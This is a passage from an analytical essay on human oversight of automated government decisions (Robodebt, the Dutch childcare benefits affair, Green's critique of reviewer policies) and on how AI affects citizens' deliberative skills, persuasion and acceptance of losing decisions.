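Some people did notice that the rule was wrong. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging did not comply with the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet the next year left this out. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who did not have the power to stop the scheme, wrote to the head of her department in 2017 to warn that it was charging people money they did not owe.

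The hearings helped only the people whose cases were heard. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that the government could not establish debts from averages alone. The department could have appealed, which would have brought the question before judges in public. Instead, it accepted the rulings in those cases and kept sending letters to everybody else.

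A court case ended the practice. Deanna Amato, with help from Victoria Legal Aid, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded that the debt was unlawful. By then the government had claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people. It has since refunded what they paid, and in September 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

The Royal Commission recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, let independent experts examine the rules behind them, and give people a clear way to seek review. It also recommended a body with the power to audit such systems. The government accepted these recommendations, at least in principle, in November 2023. From 10 December 2026, a separate change to privacy law will require organisations to state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they use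 software to make. This would help people who did not know that software was involved, but it would not have revealed to Robodebt's victims that the software was averaging their income, so the proposed outside examination of the rules matters more.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, officials were involved much more closely. The tax administration paid parents a childcare benefit and used a model to give applications a risk score. Staff manually checked the applications with the highest scores. The Dutch data protection authority reported in 2020 that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch national as a risk indicator, which was unlawful and discriminatory. A separate anti-fraud team investigated whole childminding agencies and treated their customers as suspects.

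The software chose many of the people officials investigated, but officials stopped the payments and demanded the money back. Under the prevailing interpretation of the law, a parent who could not prove she had paid her full share of the childcare costs had to repay the entire benefit for the year. A missing payment of a few hundred euros could therefore produce a debt of many thousands. This rule also made the checks look more successful than they were, because an official who searched a flagged family's paperwork for a mistake would often find one, which seemed to confirm that the family deserved suspicion.

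*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), a parliamentary committee's report, blamed the tax administration, ministers, parliament and the courts. Politicians had demanded toughness after a fraud by a Bulgarian gang became public in 2013. Officials thought the law left them no room for leniency, and the highest court for such cases agreed with them until October 2019. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax administration, wrote in a 2017 memo that it had acted wrongly in one group of cases and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not act on her advice.

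Parents and their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, kept pursuing the matter, and two journalists and two members of parliament took it up. The government resigned in January 2021. Parliament has made the repayment rules less harsh, the tax administration has stopped using the model, and recognised victims are entitled to at least €30,000. The data protection authority now also coordinates the supervision of algorithms. In 2024, a second parliamentary inquiry warned that such a scandal could happen again, and in December of that year Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensation.

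In the affair, which critics of automation often cite, a random choice of families to investigate would still have ruined many of them. The software contributed mainly by distributing the harm unfairly. Officials reviewed cases throughout but did not prevent the harm, because they too were applying the rule that caused most of it.

### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator with little control over an automated system can take the blame for its failures, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

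One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored recurring filter problems, one of which had set off the accident, and engineers had designed a control room that misled its users.

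Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Police had concluded that she was streaming a television programme at the time, so she bore some blame. The concept does not excuse operators, but it directs attention to the people who gave her the tedious job of watching a machine when she almost never had to intervene.

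A test called tracing helps decide how much a reviewer should answer for. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the requirement that a system's behaviour be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. Morris can fairly be held responsible for ignoring the proof in Rosa's file that she had a loan. The person who set the target of 150 letters a day should answer for the mistakes that nobody could have caught at that speed.

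Elish draws on a few prominent accidents, so her work cannot show how often operators take the blame unfairly. Robodebt does not fit the pattern well, because welfare recipients had to prove the software wrong and the Royal Commission held ministers and senior officials responsible, though only several years after the harm.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green found no precise definition of that word in any of the seven.

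He argues that the policies have two flaws. The first is that most research suggests people cannot do what the policies ask of them. Judges in several US jurisdictions, for example, often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same score. The second is that the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a bad system. Vendors and agencies can praise software for being more accurate than officials, then point to the officials when someone complains about its errors.

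In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation and said the technology had not failed, although he had also said that the system would be wrong about 96 per cent of the time if used alone. The detective should have checked the match, but Green thinks the chief should also have had to defend his choice to use the system.

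A Wisconsin court's ruling shows a contradiction that is common in these policies. The court allowed judges to consult a risk score at sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It then upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to show judges a score that must never change a sentence.

Green proposes that an agency justify a system publicly and win democratic approval before adopting it. The proposal would forbid some uses outright. For the others, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision requires and how well the algorithm has performed in open, rigorous tests. A trustworthy algorithm could make most decisions that need little discretion. People alone would make decisions that need a lot of discretion if the algorithm performed poorly. In cases between these two,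 people would decide by default, and the agency could introduce the algorithm only if experiments showed that it improved their decisions.

Those experiments would start with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then move to the officials who would use the system. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar approval procedure for surveillance technology, in which the city council votes after a public meeting. After the agency adopted an algorithm, it would keep monitoring how officials used it, for instance by checking their overrides for racial disparities.

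This procedure would probably have stopped Robodebt. Officials would have had to explain the averaging in a published justification, and welfare lawyers would have objected before the first letter went out. It might have done less for Dutch parents, since their parliament wanted strict enforcement and could well have approved the model. Democratic approval helps more when officials are hiding a fault than when the majority shares their assumptions.

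The proposal also requires proof for software that nobody requires for the existing arrangements. If unaided officials wrongly refuse one claim in five, those errors continue to harm claimants every year the agency spends preparing its evidence. The agency should therefore have to publish the same evidence about its present decisions, so that voters can compare them with decisions made using the software.

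### When reviewers do catch mistakes

The best reply to Green is that some reviewers succeed, and researchers know something about why. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault had made their software show wrong risk scores for some families. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in these cases, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could judge a report without relying on the score.

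Software can also help people check a case, rather than only tell them what to decide. When someone does not respond to a debt lawsuit, a US court can rule for the creditor by default, but someone should first check the creditor's documents. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that cited support for its findings. Over 204 paired comparisons, reviewers' accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from roughly 88 per cent. They made 62 per cent fewer errors about the balance of the debt and 48 per cent fewer about the debtor's address. They became much better at rejecting faulty claims, but not significantly more confident.

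This task suits review unusually well because a citation lets the reviewer see in seconds whether the address in a document matches the one in the complaint. There is no page where a reviewer can check a prediction that a family will neglect a child. An authority that wants effective review should therefore ask its officials to verify facts wherever it can, and avoid asking them whether a probability looks right.

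Reviewers do better if they form their own opinion before seeing the software's, according to experiments Green cites. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* discusses research suggesting that time pressure and complicated tasks may increase over-reliance, while having to justify oneself to others can reduce it. The effect of responsibility is less certain. In a later experiment on choosing job candidates, people checked more carefully if they had learned that the system made errors, but not if they had learned only that they were responsible for the result.

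Even a good reviewer sees only one case at a time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a design with several layers of oversight, using the example of software that transcribes job interviews and then evaluates the applicants. An official who notices a garbled transcript can replace the software's evaluation with her own. Someone who monitors the whole system can find that transcripts are worse for certain applicants and stop the evaluations. People in a third layer check compliance and can propose a remedy. The Australian tribunal had no such link to anyone obliged to stop the averaging.

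### What a decisive trial would measure

Most of this evidence comes from artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI at work. One of the few field experiments took place in a Wisconsin court, where researchers gave a judge risk scores and recommendations in randomly selected cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports that this made little overall difference to the judge's decisions. In a later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations did not make the judge more accurate and that following them automatically would have been worse. This is a reason not to assume that software always makes better decisions than officials. But the score was simple, and an experiment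 with a single judge cannot show how others would respond.

A benefits agency could run a better trial by randomly assigning claims to four groups. Software alone would decide claims in the first group, and officials alone would decide those in the second. In the third, officials would see the software's recommendation from the start, and in the fourth, only after recording their own view. An independent panel with plenty of time, and with evidence from the claimants, would then determine the right decision on each claim. Nobody should lose money because of the experiment, so the agency would hold back any refusal until the panel had checked it.

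For each group of claimants, the agency would need separate counts of the errors officials corrected and the correct results they overturned. It should also weight the mistakes by the harm they would have caused, using weights it published beforehand. The trial should last at least several months, since officials who check everything in the first week may stop after a thousand uneventful files. The agency could insert some recommendations it knew to be wrong, without telling officials which files were affected, and see how many they caught.

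Such a trial would need about 6,000 claims in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 90 to 91.5 per cent. A national agency handles that many quickly, but Cardiff's whole housing list would not fill two groups, so smaller authorities would have to pool their cases.

The trial should also track whether anyone used each correction to fix the software or the rule. In 2017, a count of successful appeals would have made the Australian safeguards look effective while the department was still sending out the same kind of unlawful debt.

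## Does AI change how citizens reason and whether they accept the outcome?

Citizens, like officials, may get out of the habit of judging for themselves. A resident who has AI explain the issues, write her comment and find a compromise may become worse at doing these things on her own. Deliberative democrats would count that as a loss even if decisions improved, because they value public discussion partly for what it teaches participants. Instrumentalists have more reason to worry about whether people who lose will accept a decision made with AI, since a good policy achieves little if people resist it.

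### Seven skills that need practice

Citizens' assemblies train "deliberative muscles" as well as producing recommendations, according to *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation DemocracyNext. The paper uses the term for abilities that weaken when people don't use them, and names seven: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. Vulnerability includes sharing feelings and putting up with conflict.

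Chwalisz and colleagues borrow the complexity scientist David Krakauer's distinction between complementary tools, which strengthen an ability, and competitive tools, which replace it. People who practise on an abacus can eventually calculate without one, but few people get better at mental arithmetic by using a calculator. The table gives some of the paper's examples.

| Skill | Competitive use of AI | Complementary use of AI |
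|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | A chatbot infers a member's position from demographic data | Questions before the meeting ask members to state their values and notice conflicts between them |
| Reasoning | AI weighs the competing views for the members | AI turns a dense briefing into a podcast or video |
| Dialogue | AI writes a member's contribution | Live translation lets members answer one another |
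| Collaboration | AI summarises the transcript and tells the group what it said | A facilitator checks a draft summary, and the group revises it |
| Facilitation | AI decides who speaks and for how long | Private prompts help an inexperienced facilitator |

By this standard, even the software that divided speaking time in the Chilean Senate's online meeting took over a job that some participants could have learned. But automating the timekeeping seems much less harmful than having AI agents argue in the members' place, because few citizens ever chair a discussion and nearly all have to live with people they disagree with.

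The paper presents the link between these skills and better decisions as a hypothesis, and leaves measuring the skills to later research. Few people now get to practise these skills in assemblies. Organisers have held just over 1,000 assemblies and similar forums worldwide, which would amount to only about 200,000 people even with 200 members each. Someone who asks a chatbot about a planning proposal is rarely doing so instead of joining an assembly. Without the chatbot, she might have read a headline or ignored the proposal.

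### Evidence from schools and offices

The clearest evidence that relying on AI can weaken people's own abilities comes from outside politics. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Students who used an ordinary chatbot to practise mathematics solved 48 per cent more practice problems correctly than students without one, but scored 17 per cent lower on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers did not significantly lower exam scores.

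Adults can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar set of coding tools. Those who used an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without one. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who only had it write the code.

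Writing is closer to what citizens do in a consultation. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues asked people to write short essays. After the first session, 15 of the 18 who had used ChatGPT could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with two of the 18 who had used no tools. The study was small, and someone can understand an argument without being able to quote it. Still, a resident who couldn't recall her own submission would struggle to defend it at a public meeting.

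These results fit the distinction between competitive and complementary tools quite well, since people learned less when AI did the task for them and more when it helped them do it. But they are little evidence about vulnerability or collaboration, which a mathematics exam doesn't require. Students also take the exam whether or not they had help, whereas many citizens would never have written to the council without AI, so a comment that AI helped to draft may be the first practice they get.

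### Evidence from political conversations

Some experiments have measured how AI affects political discussion. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Lisa Argyle, Christopher Bail and colleagues paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun control for online conversations. In some pairs, an AI assistant offered one person optional rewordings of their messages that were more polite or understanding. The other person then reported a better conversation and more respect for opponents' right to their views, but opinions on gun control did not shift.

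Chwalisz and colleagues would be wary of this tool. They list software that softens harsh language as a competitive use, because people learn to tolerate conflict by experiencing it. The experiment shows that the assistant improved the conversation. To find out whether it also weakened people's ability to tolerate conflict, researchers would have to bring the same participants back and see how they handled an angry opponent without the assistant.

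AI can also argue the opposing side in political discussions. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with language models. The models changed people's opinions mainly by making many factual claims. Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

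Being persuaded is compatible with reasoning well, and deliberation would be pointless if nobody ever changed their mind. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI model that responded to the specific evidence they gave. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This does not seem to have damaged their judgement. The danger in the British results is that a campaign could choose the more persuasive but less accurate model and use it in millions of private conversations, with no opponent present to correct it.

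People may not notice that AI is influencing them. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an AI assistant that favoured one side. According to *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), those people were more likely to argue for that side, and their opinions in a later survey moved towards it. The model was primitive by current standards and only suggested how to continue a sentence.

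If most citizens used the same few assistants, their opinions could grow more alike. Groups that used the Habermas Machine also moved closer together, but their members had contributed their own views and criticisms to the common text. Agreement that comes from a shared assistant is worth less, because it removes the independent judgements that help a large group decide correctly. Suppose 101 residents vote on which of two flood defences will work, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all follow one assistant that is right 80 per cent of the time, each resident will be right more often, but the majority will be right only 80 per cent of the time.

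Real residents never judge completely independently, since many read the same news. Many political questions also have no correct answer to check the majority against. But the example shows how tests of individual users could miss the harm, because each user would be right more often with the assistant than without it.

### When every decision goes against you

Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept a result as legitimate "losers' consent." Democracies depend on it because someone loses every vote. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could increase it by showing losers which people had disagreed with them and why.

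The participants were 181 American online workers, who voted on three proposals: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong preference for domestic over foreign job applicants. Each participant then saw three simulated decisions in a row that went against their votes.

Before the vote, about half the participants had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI system about their lives and opinions. After voting, about half saw a display that arranged the interviewees along a line by how strongly a model predicted they would support the proposal. Those who saw the display had to open three profiles, one each with low, medium and high predicted support, and could listen to recordings of those people describing their experiences. Some participants had both the interview and the display, some had only one, and some had neither.

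The display raised participants' understanding of how the group had reached the decision by 0.77 standard deviations, and their trust in it by 0.71. Their willingness to abide by the decision rose by 0.34, but that estimate was much less certain. They also saw others as more rational and more worthy of respect. They seem to have become more willing to accept losing, even though their views on the policies did not measurably change.

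These gains apply to people who had not taken the interview. Among those who had, the gain in trust was 0.53 smaller, or about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had talked about their lives for 45 minutes felt more invested and were more resentful when they lost. The interview by itself made people feel more heard, but an AI interview may also raise residents' expectations of a council that then decides against them.

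The study cannot show whether AI makes losing easier or harder to accept, because no group went through the same process with human interviewers and organisers. The participants who had neither the interview nor the display saw little more than a result, and one called the process "so impersonal". Printing the vote count and a few readers' letters in a local newspaper might also have increased trust.

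More troublingly, the researchers made everyone lose by showing each side a different set of profiles. Supporters of the $30 minimum wage saw a group that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw a group that mostly favoured it. The majorities were therefore artificial, although the recordings were genuine. One participant suspected that the percentages were invented, then felt reassured after hearing their own recording. This was reasonable in an experiment, but an official who controlled the display could use the same method to win trust for a decision that most people opposed.

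### Who would stay away

People have to be willing to join a discussion before they can accept its result. For *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany about tasks in running a public discussion, such as summarising contributions, translating them and checking facts. Each person read descriptions of six tasks, three done by AI and three by people, and said how interested they would be in taking part.

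Respondents' interest averaged 3.95 overall and was 0.30 points lower when AI did the task, a small difference of about 0.15 standard deviations. They also expected AI-run discussions to be of lower quality. They disliked AI most for some of the jobs its supporters recommend it for, such as summarising content and combining opinions, but rated it about as highly as people for fact-checking. When governments use AI in public participation, they mostly use it to make sense of contributions, which seems to conflict with the public's preferences.

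The differences between people matter more than the average. People who saw large benefits and few risks in AI were about as willing to join an AI-run discussion as a human-run one, and the reluctance came from everyone else. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn that this could create a new kind of unequal participation. For example, an assembly on police use of facial recognition would be badly unrepresentative if the people most worried about AI refused to attend because AI was running it.

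These answers were about hypothetical events. People who used the Habermas Machine tended to prefer its statements to a human mediator's, and experience might reduce the reluctance in Germany too. But people decide whether to accept an invitation before they have that experience. An organiser could offer a human facilitator to anyone who wants one, and check whether those who decline the invitation differ from those who accept.

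### Human, mixed and automated decisions

People object much more to AI that makes political decisions than to AI that helps politicians make them. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020) reports an experiment in which 572 people judged decisions by EU politicians, by AI, or by both together. They rated decisions by AI alone as the least legitimate in terms of citizens' influence, the quality of the process and the quality of the result. They thought decisions by politicians alone gave citizens the most influence, but rated joint decisions just as highly for process and results.

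Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, found a similar pattern for a more concrete decision. In 2022 they asked 1,205 Germans to judge a procedure for choosing sites for wind turbines. In one version a citizens' council proposed the sites, and in the other AI did, using data that included local people's acceptance of turbines. A public authority made the final decision in both. Respondents rated citizens' influence at about 3.0 on a five-point scale in the council version and about 2.8 in the AI version. The researchers detected no difference in how fair people found the process, how well they expected it to work, or whether they accepted the decision.

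The AI version therefore came close to matching a procedure that deliberative democrats would admire but German planners do not routinely use. Most sites are chosen through ordinary administration, and Lünich and colleagues note that the gap might have been smaller if they had compared AI with that. Much of the evidence in this area has the same limitation. A council deciding whether to adopt AI needs to know how it compares with the meetings the council holds now, which may be poorly attended.

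General surveys are less favourable to AI. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports that people in Britain and Japan were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly opposed letting machines make democratic decisions. The la Caixa Foundation reports that people in Spain ranked AI last among ways of making public decisions, behind elected representatives, public participation and experts. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes a survey of 1,198 people about tax, welfare and bail decisions. They wanted the government to use less AI in 49 per cent of their answers and more in only 19 per cent.

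The wording of the question makes a large difference. Gudiño-Rosero cites a 2024 study in which more than 60 per cent of people approved of giving AI 25 per cent of the weight in political decisions and politicians the other 75. If politicians divided their share in proportion to their votes, AI could overturn any majority smaller than two thirds. In a parliament split 60 to 40, the majority would have 45 per cent of the weight and the minority 30, so the minority would win if AI sided with it. Respondents may not have realised they were approving of giving AI this much power.

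### Losing to a machine

People who say they dislike AI decisions do not always mind when one goes against them. In *Either I win or nobody wins*, Fernández-Martínez and Pasadas del Amo asked about 3,000 people in Spain in July 2023 to choose projects for a simulated regional budget. They told participants that the winning projects had come from a majority vote, a vote in which people could see the arguments, a transparent algorithm that took everyone's votes into account, or an opaque algorithm. Half saw their own choices win, and half saw other projects win.

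Whether people got what they wanted affected their satisfaction far more than the procedure did. The procedure did matter among the losers, however, who were most satisfied when the opaque algorithm had chosen and significantly less satisfied with every other procedure, including the transparent algorithm. One possible explanation is that people feel rejected when they lose to neighbours, but not when a machine chooses for reasons no one can see. The paper's title suggests a similar explanation, but the result does not establish why the losers felt this way.

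Experiments outside politics have had mixed results. In six experiments reported by HKUST (2026), more than 2,500 participants imagined a dispute at work and accepted unfavourable decisions more readily from AI than from a human manager. In *AI-Based Decision Making*, Esch, Fares and colleagues told 329 people that either a lecturer or AI had assigned their university course topics, and found that their reactions depended on whether they liked the topic. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer AI in Fairness-Related Decisions* describes a study in which participants preferred an algorithm to a person as the decision-maker but afterwards found its decisions less fair. A government therefore cannot rely on opinion polls to predict how people will react when a decision goes against them.

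The Spanish result should worry deliberative democrats more than a finding that people disliked AI would, because the losers were most content with the procedure that gave them the least to argue with. If that holds for real budgets, a mayor who wanted to avoid disputes would have a motive to choose an opaque algorithm and not explain it.

### Why acceptance is not legitimacy

Surveys can measure whether people accept a decision, but not whether they should. Many Australians paid their Robodebt demands, but paying did not make the debts lawful. Conversely, a candidate's supporters may reject an honest vote count because the candidate told them it was rigged.

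Acceptance still matters because people who think a decision is fair are more likely to comply with it, and widespread anger may be the first sign that something has gone wrong. But acceptance is useful evidence of legitimacy only if people know enough to object, and the participants who trusted the false majorities on the display did not know enough.

An instrumentalist can reply that people mostly care about results, whatever they say about procedures, and some experimental evidence supports this. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel 2026) describes a study in which participants earned money and paid 30 per cent of it as tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. They could give up some of their earnings for more influence over which organisations received the tax. The more influence they could get, the more they paid for it, and the more honestly they paid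 their tax. Most participants expected others to choose organisations that they also found acceptable, and the researchers concluded that participants had bought influence mainly to direct the money where they wanted, rather than to take part for its own sake.

If so, approval of AI should grow once it starts to produce good decisions. People were once nervous about lifts without operators, but few would now want the operators back. People may be hostile to AI in government partly because most have never knowingly benefited from it.

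The evidence suggests that experiencing an algorithm's decisions may not be enough to change people's views of AI in public policy. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* summarises a field experiment by the political scientists Yotam Margalit and Raviv. They hired more than 1,500 American online workers and told them that either an algorithm or a member of staff had chosen them for a better-paid or worse-paid task. Several days later, workers told that the algorithm had chosen them were no more or less favourable to AI in public policy than the others, even if they had been given the better-paid task. The content of the task did affect their views: workers who read experts' comments on the benefits of AI became slightly more favourable to it, and according to King's College London, learning about risks such as racial bias reduced support.

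One job assignment is a weak test of what years of good public services would do, but it suggests that governments should not expect people to generalise from a benefit payment that arrived on time. They would have to publish results, and their choice of comparison would matter. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a survey of more than 11,000 people in which thinking first about AI made them more concerned about discrimination by human recruiters, while thinking first about human discrimination made them less concerned about discrimination by AI. An agency could therefore win approval for mediocre software by reminding people of its officials' failings. Publishing error rates for both the software and the officials would be more honest and would give citizens a reason for their approval.

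Procedures also affect acceptance. *What Do People Want From Algorithms?* (2025) found that people were more willing to accept government algorithms that came with notice, an explanation, an opportunity for a hearing and human involvement. The law already favours most of these safeguards. But a hearing that never changes a decision might reassure the public as much as one that can, so an authority could not tell from public approval alone whether its hearings worked.

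### After a binding decision

Most of these studies ended within hours or days, and none of their political decisions took effect. Ticking a box to say you would abide by a $30 minimum wage has no consequences. A café owner who had to pay it might go to court, cut staff or vote for another party, and might do so whether AI or neighbours had organised the discussion.

Cities that let residents allocate part of the budget every year could track whether those whose projects lost take part again the following year. If they returned as often after an AI-supported round as after an ordinary one, that would be better evidence of consent than a questionnaire. A fall in complaints would be harder to interpret, since people also stop complaining when they think nobody is listening.

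The cities could study skills in the same way. After three years, residents who had used AI throughout could discuss a new proposal in small groups without it, alongside residents who had used human-run meetings and others who had only voted in elections. Observers who did not know which residents had used AI or attended meetings could judge whether they answered one another's objections. If the AI users did worse than people from the human-run meetings but better than those who had only voted, a city should hold human-run meetings for everyone if it could afford them, and otherwise offer the AI rather than nothing.
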